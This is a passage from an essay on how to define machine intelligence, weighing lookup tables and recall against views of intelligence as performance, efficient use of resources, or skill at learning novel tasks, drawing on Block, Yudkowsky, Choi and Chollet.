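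The calculations do count against a different claim, that a conversation is not reliable evidence of intelligence because the machine might have memorised it. In a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber calls this the best argument against such tests, and replies that a test of a few seconds is "no Turing Test at all". In a passage McDermott quotes, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his test thinks. They do not think he was proposing a definition. If they are right, a table that could never exist is not a counterexample to his claim.

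But this defence works only for long, open-ended tests, not for short ones like a times table test. It also can't protect a definition like Legg and Hutter's, whose formula counts any agent that succeeds, whether or not anybody could build it.

### Not caring how a machine succeeds

Legg and Hutter find it "worrisome" that a machine like Block's could pass the Turing test without any apparent intelligence, and they admit that their own measure is open to the same challenge. They still accept the result because they want to identify machines that can solve a huge range of problems. Likewise, they hold that understanding matters only if it measurably affects performance.

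This defends the performance view without changing it, but whether it answers Block depends on what the definition is for. Someone who only wants problems solved has little reason to care which of two equally successful machines is reasoning. However, Legg and Hutter also say that a formal definition must describe something people can reasonably call intelligence, and they support theirs by deriving it from experts' definitions of human intelligence. Block's example is evidence that their definition does not meet this requirement if people who understand how the machine works refuse to call it intelligent. McDermott, who disagrees with Block, reports that almost everyone who hears the argument accepts its conclusion.

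Legg and Hutter could answer with another of their remarks, that a high score means something even to people who wouldn't call it intelligence, because the machine would be powerful and flexible. That seems right, but Block could agree, since he never denied that the machine would be useful.

### Who gets credit for the stored answers

Another response, which Block himself gives, is that the intelligence behind the conversation belongs to the people who wrote the replies. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and the others might say, "Jones thought of that pun—he is so clever." Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because there is an intelligent person at the other end. Unlike that person, who has to hear the question, the programmers finish their work before the judge types anything.

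McDermott argues this difference in timing doesn't matter. If an actor pretending to be Aunt Bertha typed the replies live, the judge would be talking to the actor. Now suppose a vast team of actors records replies to everything the judge might say next, then to everything the judge might say in the next two messages, and so on until they have covered the whole hour. McDermott sees no point at which the recordings stop passing on the actors' thoughts.

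Yudkowsky's post *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) similarly asks where the table came from, since a table that contained good replies by chance would be extremely improbable. The post is about consciousness, but its method also applies to intelligence. If someone made the table by running a detailed model of a human brain on every possible input, the table is like a mobile phone relaying a philosopher's words. If someone picked it out of a huge bin of random tables because it gave good replies, whatever did the picking deserves the credit.

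This response changes the performance view, because two machines with identical results could now differ in intelligence depending on where their answers came from. No test of performance would reveal the difference. It is hard to avoid this by crediting the writers and the table together, as with the librarian and the library, because the table would keep giving good replies after all its writers had died.

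But the credit doesn't always stay with the author. Block accepts that if people built a machine with general methods of learning and problem-solving, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. Choi makes a similar point about a rulebook for answering questions in Chinese. Its author had to understand a great deal to write it, but the finished book can answer questions the author never considered, so the intelligence is now in the book. On both accounts, a machine earns credit of its own by going beyond the answers someone stored in it.

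For the pharmacist who remembers that two drugs are dangerous together, this reasoning credits the researchers with discovering the danger and the pharmacist with noticing the drugs on the prescription. Chess endgame tables are less straightforward because a program, not a person, worked out most of the moves. Any credit for intelligence would presumably go to that program or to the people who wrote it.

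A lookup table's answers can't be traced to a source if the table came about by pure chance. Yudkowsky considers such a table and says that, in his opinion, it would not be conscious, because consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs. Block likewise concludes that a lookup machine created by a cosmic accident would not be intelligent. Both conclusions depend on what happens inside the machine, so asking who deserves credit for the answers can't replace the objection from mechanism.

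### When the conversation outlasts the table

A table made for an hour-long conversation contains no replies for the sixty-first minute, while a person could carry on. Perhaps, then, the test should have no fixed length. Block replies that if intelligence required being able to go on forever, no human would have it, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

A critic might answer that people stop only because they get tired or die, and that their way of using language would let them continue if they had unlimited memory and patience. Block agrees. But this answer compares the mechanism people use with the one the table uses, and he says a definition of intelligence has to make that comparison.

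He makes the same reply to an amendment he attributes to Dennett. The amendment would define intelligence as responding sensibly without an "exponential explosion", which happens when each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. The table fails this condition because every extra exchange multiplies its size. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* notes that a table grows with its number of entries even under the most efficient encoding. But the condition concerns how the machine works, so anyone who adopts it has moved to the mechanism view.

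Block also thinks that the amendment is hard to state properly. A big enough table might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough. But if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also rely on methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks. Some machines that he doubts are intelligent might also pass, such as one that predicts what a person will type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. That machine could run for a year using the same equations as for an hour.

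On the performance view, the time limit counts against the table however the machine works inside, because stopping after an hour is a failure of performance. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) similarly argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. This strategy leaves the performance view unchanged, but it works only against a table that is too small for the tests, and Block can always imagine a bigger one. Legg and Hutter's formula can't exclude all such tables either, since a finite table could get almost the highest possible score.

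### Whether intuitions about huge tables are reliable

The objection depends on people's confidence that the machine isn't intelligent, and perhaps nobody should be confident about something with 10^400 entries. Dennett has called the table a "fantasy", in a passage Yudkowsky quotes. Block himself warns, in another context, that intuitions about strange thinking machines are easy to manipulate. He once described a robot controlled by an army of little people and argued that it had no mind. The philosopher William Lycan replied that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and standing inside a real brain might conclude that the brain had no mind either. Block says he tried to avoid this problem with the table by tracing the intuition to its source, which he thinks is the extreme simplicity of the processing.

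McDermott thinks people imagine a clerk looking things up, notice that the clerk understands nothing, and conclude that the machine doesn't either. He calls this "misplaced anthropomorphism", because the clerk stands for only the lookup routine, which is a small part of a system that also includes the table.

McDermott also offers an argument that doesn't rely on intuition. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind and is as intelligent as she is. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by replacing a loop with its repeated steps written out in sequence. Since the test lasts only an hour, enough of these changes could turn the whole program into a giant table of "if the judge has typed this, reply with that", without changing its replies. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, finds no plausible answer, and concludes that nobody can simply dismiss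 the possibility that the table is intelligent too.

The lack of a clear stopping point is weaker evidence than McDermott suggests. Removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but after enough removals there is no heap. The changes also move the work to an earlier time. The original program works out a reply when it gets a question, while the final one looks up a reply that something must have worked out beforehand, most likely by running the model of Aunt Bertha on every question. McDermott calls the changes "perfectly mindless", but Yudkowsky points out that filling in a table from a model of a brain would mean simulating an unimaginable number of people. If so, the thinking happened while the table was being made, which again raises the question of who gets the credit.

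Doubting the intuition defends the performance view without changing it, since it removes the main reason for calling the table unintelligent, but it gives no reason to call the table intelligent. Intuitions about smaller tables don't settle the dispute either. Anyone can picture a child reading an answer off a times table and see that the child isn't multiplying, but small tables succeed at only a few things, so they also rate low on the performance view. The objection and the performance view disagree only about tables that succeed almost everywhere, which nobody can picture.

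## The view that intelligence is efficient use of resources

On the efficiency view, intelligence is success at goals relative to the resources used. A lookup table big enough to carry on an hour's conversation would need far more matter than the universe contains, which gives a reason not to call it intelligent. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky equates intelligence with "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers, and "cross-domain" excludes a machine like Deep Blue, which can do this only in chess.

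Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expressed this view as a ratio in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He starts from Legg and Hutter's definition, then considers two agents that are about equally good at getting what they want, though one needs far more resources. The one that needs less seems to be acting more intelligently, so he suggests defining intelligence as "optimization power divided by resources used". He calls this an imprecise working definition. Whether recall does well under it depends on which resources are counted.

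### Optimisation power in bits

The top half has a more exact definition. To find an agent's optimisation power, Yudkowsky ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller their share of the total, the greater the optimisation power:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

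Someone who gets the second best of 16 flats has an outcome that only two of the 16 equal or beat. A random choice would do as well one time in eight, which corresponds to 3 bits. Each further bit halves that probability. If some outcomes are more likely than others to begin with, the calculation weights them by their probability without optimisation.

This figure measures how rare a good result is, which can be very different from how hard it is to get. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* compared two tasks that each require producing ten million binary digits. In the first, the digits must all be the same, and in the second, they must play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, so meeting it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Many more strings make a pleasant song, so the second task takes fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder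 than writing the few lines of code that can do the first. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the short program immediately. An agent that tried strings at random, and learned only whether each one passed, would find the first task harder than the song.

So an agent that already knows the answer gets the same number of bits as one that struggles to find it. Another commenter objected that the measure ignores how many attempts the agent made. Dividing by resources accounts for those attempts.

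### Opening a safe

Suppose a safe has a six-digit code, and only one of the million possible codes opens it. Opening it takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits of optimisation, whoever does it. One person remembers the code and enters it in five seconds. Another doesn't know the code and tries 000000, 000001 and so on. On average this takes half a million tries, which at five seconds each is about 29 days without sleep. If time is the only resource counted, the person who remembers the code is about half a million times more efficient.

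That seems a strange result for someone who has only typed six digits, but perhaps trying every code isn't very clever either. A better comparison is a detective who suspects that the owner used an anniversary and gets in on the tenth try. Most people would call that intelligent, yet the detective scores only a tenth as much as the person who remembered the code. Hardly any method can score higher than recall if we count only the resources used at the time.

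### Which costs to include

How efficient recall is depends on where the remembered code came from. If the person originally found it by trying every code, the first opening took 29 days, and remembering the code saves time only on later openings. After 100 openings they average about seven hours each, while someone who forgot the code every time would still average 29 days. If the person chose the code when they set the lock, nobody had to search for it, and recall is as efficient as it looks. If a locksmith did the searching and passed on the code, whether to count the locksmith's time against the person who now opens the safe is much the same question as who gets credit for stored answers.

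Yudkowsky noticed this problem with Deep Blue. When people can see an obvious program that solves many problems, they are no more impressed by all its solutions together than by the writing of the program. Deep Blue's programmers only had to write it once, although the machine had to search for its moves again in every game. A commenter thought this reasoning had an absurd consequence. A program that played perfect draughts had recently been written, so playing draughts should now require no optimisation. Another replied that a known solution still takes optimisation to produce. The same is true of chess endgame tables, which take very little computing to consult but took an enormous amount to build.

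Storage is also a resource. A six-digit code takes about 20 bits to store and makes about 20 bits of optimisation possible, because both figures come from picking one code out of a million. Someone who remembers the unrelated codes of 1,000 safes has to store about 20,000 bits to achieve 20,000 bits of optimisation. The rule "try every code in order" would also open all the safes, though it would take about 79 years. If the rule takes 200 bits to write down, it yields 100 bits of optimisation per bit stored, and this ratio rises with each new safe.

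Measuring efficiency by time therefore makes recall look more intelligent than searching, while measuring it by storage makes recall look less intelligent. Counting both requires deciding how many seconds should count as equal to one bit of storage, which the definition doesn't specify.

### Choi's intelligence density

Choi counts only storage. He defines a system's intelligence density as

log N ÷ C

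where C is the length in bits of the program and data needed to specify the system, and N is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Outputs are independent if none of them helps to predict another, so a machine can't raise its score by rephrasing the same answer.

Choi's main example is multiplication. A table for the numbers up to ten has 100 entries. At 7 bits each it takes up 700 bits, and dividing log₂ 100, about 6.6, by 700 gives a density of 0.0095. For a table of the numbers up to 100, with 10,000 entries, Choi again allows 7 bits per entry and gives a density of 0.00005. It should be 0.00019, since log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3 and the table would take up 70,000 bits. But 7 bits per entry are also too few, because products up to 10,000 need 14. At 14 bits, the table takes up 140,000 bits and has a density of 0.000095, a hundredth of the smaller table's. Choi's point that a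 table's density falls as it grows still holds.

Long multiplication needs the small table plus, by Choi's estimate, about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits. The total is 800 bits, however long the numbers are.

| Length of each number | Size of table | Density of table | Density of procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 700 bits | 0.0095 | 0.0083 |
| Two digits | 140,000 bits | 0.000095 | 0.017 |
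| Three digits | 20 million bits | 0.000001 | 0.025 |

For single digits, the table is slightly denser, because the procedure includes the same table plus some rules that single digits don't require. For two-digit numbers, the procedure is already 175 times as dense as the table.

Density alone would be a poor measure of intelligence. A single logic gate, which combines two binary digits into one, has a density of 0.25, higher than anything in the table above. A human brain, whose size Choi estimates at about 10^14 bits, has a tiny density in any one subject. He therefore relies on his test for knowing, which the procedure passes and the lookup table fails, because only the lookup table has to grow as the numbers get longer. An examiner can apply the test by choosing numbers too long for anyone to have memorised their product and checking whether the system gets from each step to the next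 by a short, regular rule.

Recall alone always fails this test if the domain has no limit. It is less clear what the test shows about a domain that can't grow. Choi says a logic gate doesn't know its domain because the domain can't be extended, and by the same reasoning nobody could know the months of the year.

### When learning lowers the score

Suppose a pharmacist has memorised 1,000 dangerous drug combinations at 40 bits each, a density of about 0.00025. If the pharmacist learns another 1,000, the storage doubles but log N increases by only 1, so the density drops to 0.00014. The score has nearly halved, even though the pharmacist is better at the job and patients are safer.

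Choi accepts that stored results lower density, but says that they give people speed in return. He points out that a system that took minutes to multiply 3 by 4 would seem less intelligent than one that answered in a second. People seem to make this trade all the time. In *Memory as a Computational Resource*, Dasgupta and Gershman (2021) review evidence that people store the results of past computations and reuse them in mental arithmetic, mental imagery, planning and judging probabilities. They treat this as an efficient use of limited resources, so the stored results that lower a person's score also help them think within those limits.

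His growth test partly answers the objection. A person who learns the times table by heart can still work out 743 × 862 on paper, so they still know multiplication, though with a lower density. But the test doesn't help the pharmacist if no short rule predicts which drugs are dangerous together. Anyone who wants to get the combinations right then has to memorize them more or less one by one, so a low density reflects the subject more than the person.

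The test also gives an odd result for a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. The circuit carries digits much as a child does, and it can add any of about 3 × 10^38 pairs without storing any sums. But a circuit for numbers twice as long needs about twice as many gates, so its description grows in proportion to log N and its density stays roughly constant. Choi therefore concludes that such a circuit computes addition without knowing it.

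Choi contrasts the circuit with a man who can add only single digits but has a scratchpad. The man reuses the same small rule, so he can add numbers of any length and passes the test. Longer numbers need more paper, but Choi doesn't count the paper. If he did, nobody would pass, because just writing down the two numbers takes about log N bits, so the density could never rise much above 1. Choi has a reason for leaving the paper out, since computer scientists ordinarily distinguish a program from the space it works in. Still, the man passes and the circuit fails partly because of this choice about which resources to count.

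### What counts as a resource

Yudkowsky admitted that dividing by "total resources" was "handwaving". The economist Robin Hanson had objected that it made little sense, and proposed using a production function, which describes how output depends on each of several inputs. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives an example of how simple division can mislead. One mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations, and another 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably much better designed, because finding an 80-bit solution by random trial takes about a trillion times as many attempts as finding a 40-bit one. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the safe, where a seventh digit adds only 3.3 bits but makes the search ten times as long.

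Memories are especially hard to count because they usually aren't interchangeable, as processor cycles are. Yudkowsky asks how much resource someone has used if they write an essay that draws on a thousand memories. Economists compare unlike things by their market prices, but he objects that this only leaves the valuing to someone else, who may be bad at it.

A commenter suggested that something is a resource if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. On this definition, the person who opens the safe uses up five seconds but not the memory, which remains afterwards. The space the memory occupies is a resource only if something else could use it, which is easy to check on a full hard disk but not in a brain. Chen says that people can describe a machine's memory as full or say that the machine needs more, but neither makes sense in the same way for a person, so a definition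 that relied on memory might measure different things in machines and people.

Physics might provide a common unit, but it doesn't settle which physical resource to count. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work a system gets for each unit of information it processes irreversibly. Fagan uses a separate ratio for information the system preserves, and calls that ratio consciousness in a purely operational sense. On this measure of intelligence, storing a code and leaving it intact would presumably add little irreversible processing, while half a million failed tries could add a lot.

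*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) compares the energy used by a memoriser and a rule learner in a toy calculation. Each situation has two binary features, and only one of them determines the right action. The rule learner stores that feature, while the memoriser stores the right action for all four combinations. Both are always right in training, but the memoriser uses 50% more energy because the calculation assumes that it erases three bits per round and the rule learner two. In another test across 1,000 environments with varying numbers of irrelevant features, the rule learner gets a perfect score of 1 and the memoriser gets 0.54.

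Djordjevic reports success and efficiency separately instead of dividing one by the other. His efficiency score measures how much useful structure a system gains for the energy it spends, so a trained system that has stopped learning scores zero however capable it is. He says a score of zero shouldn't count as zero intelligence.

Yudkowsky also thought he might have to give up the ratio and just rank one mind above another when it does better with the same resources. Human engineers would still rank above natural selection, since he argues that they would have produced far better designs given the same 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, 10^44 experiments. But this method can't rank every pair. If storage counts as a resource, it can't rank the person who remembers 1,000 codes against the person who tries every code, because the first uses less time and the second uses less storage.

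### Whether efficiency belongs in the definition

Legg and Hutter think adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to say that the immensely powerful machines people then built weren't intelligent. They also imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human, and say nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. They consider efficiency an important goal for AI research, and agents that learn quickly from experience score higher on their measure, but they don't count computing resources as part of intelligence.

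The rat example, like MIRI's example of the two agents, compares two agents that achieve equally much, though one uses less. Muehlhauser expects people to favour the frugal one, while Legg and Hutter expect them not to care. Perhaps both are right, because people notice the use of some resources more than others. Someone who solves a puzzle in one minute seems brighter than someone who takes an hour, but few people would consider the weight of their brains. If so, it is harder to argue that efficiency explains why recall doesn't seem intelligent, because recall saves time and effort, the resources whose use people notice most.

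Efficiency can also be part of the goal instead of part of the definition. Suppose the safe contains £1,000 and the room costs £1 a minute to rent. The person who remembers the code keeps nearly all the money, while the one who tries every code owes about £42,000 in rent. The performance view can then rank them by results alone, and the goal determines how much a minute is worth. But this counts only the resources whose use lowers the agent's score in that environment. In Legg and Hutter's measure the agent and the environment take turns, so an agent loses nothing by thinking for a century or by storing a table larger than the universe, and Block's machine would keep its full score.

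Another approach is to fix the resources in advance. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), call an agent bounded-optimal if, roughly, its program is the best one for its particular machine and environment. They proposed this as a goal for AI because no real system can be perfectly rational. Their definition doesn't need an exchange rate between time and storage. The best program for multiplication might be mostly a table on a machine with plenty of storage and a tight deadline, but it would be the procedure on one with little storage and time to spare. Recall would then be the intelligent choice whenever storing answers was the best use of the machine. But a very simple machine can also have a best possible program, so bounded optimality alone can't show that a person is more intelligent than a noughts and crosses machine that makes perfect use of its few parts.

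## The view that intelligence shows only on new problems

On the novelty view, people and machines show intelligence only when they face tasks they were not prepared for. A remembered answer is a product of earlier intelligence, often someone else's. Suppose a pharmacist works out that two drugs are dangerous together and writes a warning on a card. The card is useful, but nobody would call it intelligent, and reading it takes far less intelligence than working out the warning did. Repeating an answer from memory takes little more intelligence than reading the card.

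*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) notes that people in several fields, from philosophy of mind to design, have long distinguished the process of intelligence from its products. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, builds on this distinction by formally defining a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the "generalization difficulty" of the tasks. Priors are what the system already knows about a task, and generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the test goes beyond the training. This definition is also based on efficiency, but the resource it counts is information about the task, not time or storage. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a comparison of skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

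### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can give a machine any level of skill without making it more intelligent. One way is to build in the answers. For instance, an engineer could solve a question from an intelligence test and write the solution as a program. As with the machine that looked up its replies, the credit goes to the programmer, and Chollet thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

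The other way is to add training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations along with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. How much a new situation can differ from the stored ones before the program fails depends only on how it measures similarity, so more data doesn't improve its ability to generalize. But with unlimited examples it could master any video game, because every situation would closely match a stored one.

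Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions within days found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet's objection differs from Block's, which was that the processing in his machine was too simple. A program like OpenAI Five does very complicated processing, but Chollet argues that we can infer little about its intelligence from its score unless we also know how much practice and built-in knowledge went into it.

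### The learner and the skill program

Chollet's formal definition separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. A skill program takes in a situation, such as a chess position, and gives a response, such as a move. It is a frozen version of what the learner can do at one task at one time.

During training, the learner produces a skill program, the program responds to a situation, and the task returns a score and feedback. The learner uses the feedback to update itself and produce another program, repeating this until training ends. The final program then responds to a series of test situations without the learner. Its skill is its average score across all the tests the task could generate.

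On this account, skill belongs to the program and intelligence to the system that produced it. A table of remembered answers is at most a skill program. The distinction is easy to see in AI, where the training algorithm is separate from the trained network, but harder to see in people, who learn and use skills with the same brain. Chollet calls the frozen test a conceptual device and says it differs from a child's school test because the child keeps adapting during the test.

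### The formula

In slightly simplified notation, Chollet's measure is:

I = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is how much we value solving it. C is one possible curriculum, or course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the learner to θ, so a learner that often fails to reach θ scores lower.

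The other three terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which also sets the weights in universal intelligence. Chollet writes H(S) for the length in bits of S, the shortest program that solves the task, and H(S | L) for the length of the shortest program that produces S when given L. If L is the learner before training, its priors are:

P = [H(S) − H(S | L)] ÷ H(S)

P is the share of the solution that the learner already has. Knowing how to cook adds almost nothing to P for chess, because it doesn't help to produce the solution.

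Experience, E, is the relevant information that the learner receives in training, also measured as a share of H(S). Each step adds only information that is still new to the learner. Suppose one learner absorbs everything from the training material in ten steps, and another needs 100 steps of the same material. Steps after the tenth add nothing to the fast learner's E, but all 100 count towards the slow learner's.

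Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither the training nor the learner's prior knowledge supplies. If T is the shortest program that gets everything right in training, then:

GD = H(S | T, L) ÷ H(S)

If the simplest behaviour that worked in training also works in the test, the generalization difficulty (GD) is zero, and the task adds nothing to the learner's intelligence score.

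Chollet gives an example in which remembering the training data helps with a new case. A program learns that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it gets the next number wrong, because −0.1 is labeled "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get this right, though it would take more space to write down. If −0.1 had been labeled "false", the short rule would have been right instead.

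Like universal intelligence, this measure depends on the choice of programming language. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, considers a task whose GD is 1 bit out of 100, or 0.01. In a language where both lengths are a million bits longer, the GD is 1,000,001 out of 1,000,100, or nearly 1. A task that needed almost no generalisation now seems to need almost as much as possible. Researchers could agree on one language, but no program can compute H, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin. Gurevich thinks Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on this mathematics, which can serve as inspiration.

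### Two learners with the same skill

Asha and Tom learn a new card game, and both end up winning 80% of their games. The shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Each of them already knows 100 bits of it from other card games. The lessons supply another 400 bits, and the players have to work out the remaining 500 for themselves. Asha remembers the lessons the first time, which takes 20 hours. Tom retains nothing until he goes through them for the sixth time, after 120 hours. A third player, Mei, arrives having memorised a complete solution. If the value of the game is 1 and all three are certain to reach this level, their scores are:

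| Player | Skill | GD | P | E | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Tom | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| Mei | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Asha scores five times as much as Tom, although they play equally well. Mei scores zero for this game because she had nothing left to learn or work out. The complete table that got the highest possible score for universal intelligence would get zero here for the same reason.

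But Asha beats Tom only because she has a better memory. So although a stored solution adds nothing to a learner's score under the formula, remembering lessons can raise it a great deal if the learner then goes beyond what they taught.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between skill and efficiency in AI agents that practised chess, Go and Hex. The underlying models stayed the same, but between rounds each agent could revise its notes, strategies and small programs for later games. The researchers tested the agents on games they hadn't learned from, and divided each agent's improvement by the cost of its practice. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but improved by only 57 percentage points per $1,000, compared with 298 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

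On the harder of two chess settings, both agents gained about 36 points, but Fable 5 started at 37.5% and Sol near zero. Chollet's formula would also count what each model already knew about chess, which this study reflects only in the starting scores. Sol also didn't learn efficiently in every game. In NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, its average score fell from about 570 to 420 with practice.

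### Skill as evidence in people and machines

People tend to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The writer Pamela McCorduck called this the "AI effect". It can seem unfair, since a person who beat the world chess champion would be considered very bright. Chollet argues that treating people and machines differently here is reasonable. A person who plays chess well must have learned it within one lifetime, using abilities that would also have let them learn many other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers or from more practice than any person could ever get.

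Chess shows how the inference can mislead. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell noted that chess involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. People use these abilities to play, so it seemed that a machine would need them too. Deep Blue won without most of them, and Chollet says its builders learned little about human thought.

The same score supports different conclusions about a person and a machine because we know different things about how each got it. If we knew exactly what a machine had started with and how much it had practised, its skill could be good evidence of intelligence too. Inferring intelligence from skill is also less safe for people than Chollet suggests, because some people practise a single skill for an extraordinary amount of time.

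### Making the goal new

*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) gives the example of two students who practised repeating strings of digits from memory in a study by the psychologists Chase and Ericsson. A typical adult manages about seven digits, but after some 250 hours of practice these students managed 68 and 82. After another 350 hours, one of them reached 106. This doesn't show that the students had amazing memories in general, because other research has found that practice with digits doesn't even improve people's memory for letters.

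Gignac and Szodorai use the term "expertise" for such performance, which people gain through long practice. They define achievement as success in a particular area through teaching or practice, and they distinguish both from intelligence. A bar exam measures achievement because law graduates study for it. Intelligence helps people achieve things, but scores on intelligence tests and achievement tests share less than half their variance.

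They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]". "Maximal" means that intelligence is what someone can do at their best, rather than what they usually do. For machines, they change the wording to "successfully achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms". They say their definition has much in common with Legg and Hutter's, but criticise that definition for not saying that the goals must be new.

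By this definition, recalling the solution to a familiar problem is not intelligence, however useful it is. But a goal can be new even when the answer is in memory. To illustrate objective scoring, Gignac and Szodorai describe a multiple-choice vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous". The test-taker may never have seen the question, but answers it mainly by recalling what the word means. Such questions measure intelligence only if a new question is enough. If the answer also has to be new, they mostly measure achievement.

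### Degrees of novelty

A problem can be more or less new. Suppose a pharmacist has memorised that children who weigh 10, 20 and 30 kg need 150, 300 and 450 mg of a medicine. The correct dose is always 15 mg per kilogram, but the pharmacist may not know that. The table shows the dose that each of four methods gives for three children.

| Method | 20 kg | 22 kg | 36 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 300 mg | no answer | no answer |
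| Nearest stored case | 300 mg | 300 mg | 450 mg |
| Interpolation between stored cases | 300 mg | 330 mg | no answer |
| General rule | 300 mg | 330 mg | 540 mg |

Only exact matching relies on recall alone. Copying the nearest case gives the 22 kg child slightly too little and the 36 kg child much too little. Interpolation works between the stored weights, and the rule also works beyond them. But a pharmacist who has seen only the three doses can't be sure the rule still holds there, since for many medicines the dose stops rising at some weight.

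The more answers someone has memorised, the fewer problems are new to them. If they had memorised a dose for every 100 grams of body weight, copying the nearest one would be almost exactly right for any child between 10 and 30 kg. Training data increases skill in this way, so a test can be hard for one person but require only recall from another.

Chollet has his own scale of generalisation. "Local" generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in unfamiliar photographs, and would include the nearest-case method. "Broad" generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole area of activity, as when a robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never entered. "Extreme" generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

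He uses the word more narrowly than people often do, because he requires uncertainty. A program with a proven method for sorting lists doesn't generalise, in his sense, when it sorts a new list. By the same reasoning, a child who multiplies two new numbers by a method the teacher supplied isn't generalising, though a child who discovered the method would be. Both children would pass Choi's test for knowing multiplication, and Choi considers knowing different in kind from memorising.

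It also matters who the problem is new to. An exam question may be new to a pupil but not to the teacher, who prepared the class for that kind of question. Chollet wants tests of intelligence to use problems that neither the machine nor its developers have seen, because otherwise success may show only that the developers planned well.

### Tests that measure learning

Legg and Hutter remark that solving a hard problem at once shows experience rather than intelligence. Solving it eventually may not take much intelligence either, since trying a huge number of possible solutions might be enough. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

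Most standard intelligence tests don't directly measure the ability to learn. Legg and Hutter call them "static" because they test what people know and whether they can solve one-off problems. Good learners will often have learned more, so their ability may show up indirectly in their scores. But someone who learns very well and had little schooling may get a low score. Legg and Hutter argue that it would be a mistake to call that person unintelligent if intelligence is the capacity to learn.

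In a "dynamic" test, the tester sets a problem, gives feedback on the answer and sets another, to see how well the person adapts. Such tests take a lot of the tester's time, and a tester who acts as a teacher may influence the results. For machines, Legg and Hutter suggest automating the tester.

A test of reasoning stops being new if people take it again. In a study by Bors and Vigneau that Gignac and Szodorai describe, people took the same 36-question test of visual patterns three times, about 45 days apart. On average they got about two more questions right each time. Later studies suggested that the gains came from familiarity with the format and better test-taking, not better reasoning. Chollet's ARC puzzles are meant to avoid this by being new to everyone who attempts them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts how many actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game.

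### Children, adults and people who have stopped learning

Chen objects that if intelligence is efficient learning, children may be more intelligent than adults, since many studies find that children learn better. People would then become less intelligent as they grew up, which is not how anyone normally uses the word. The formula does not count an adult's greater knowledge in their favour. An adult who speaks Spanish may need few lessons to learn Italian, but the formula treats the Spanish as prior knowledge, just as it would treat extra lessons as experience.

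Chollet could reply that a fair comparison requires a level of skill that everyone being compared can reach. A typical six-year-old can't learn to understand a mortgage contract, however many lessons they get, so it makes no sense to ask whether a child or an adult learns this more efficiently. This reply only narrows the objection, because the child may still learn more efficiently on tasks that both can master, such as picking up the accent of a new language.

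The choice of required level also matters because learners can overtake each other. In another of Chen's examples, one student quickly learns 90% of a subject and then slows down, while a second takes longer to reach 90% but learns the rest faster. Chen sees no clear way to say which is more intelligent. With Chollet's formula, the first might score higher if the required level is 90%, and the second if it is 99%.

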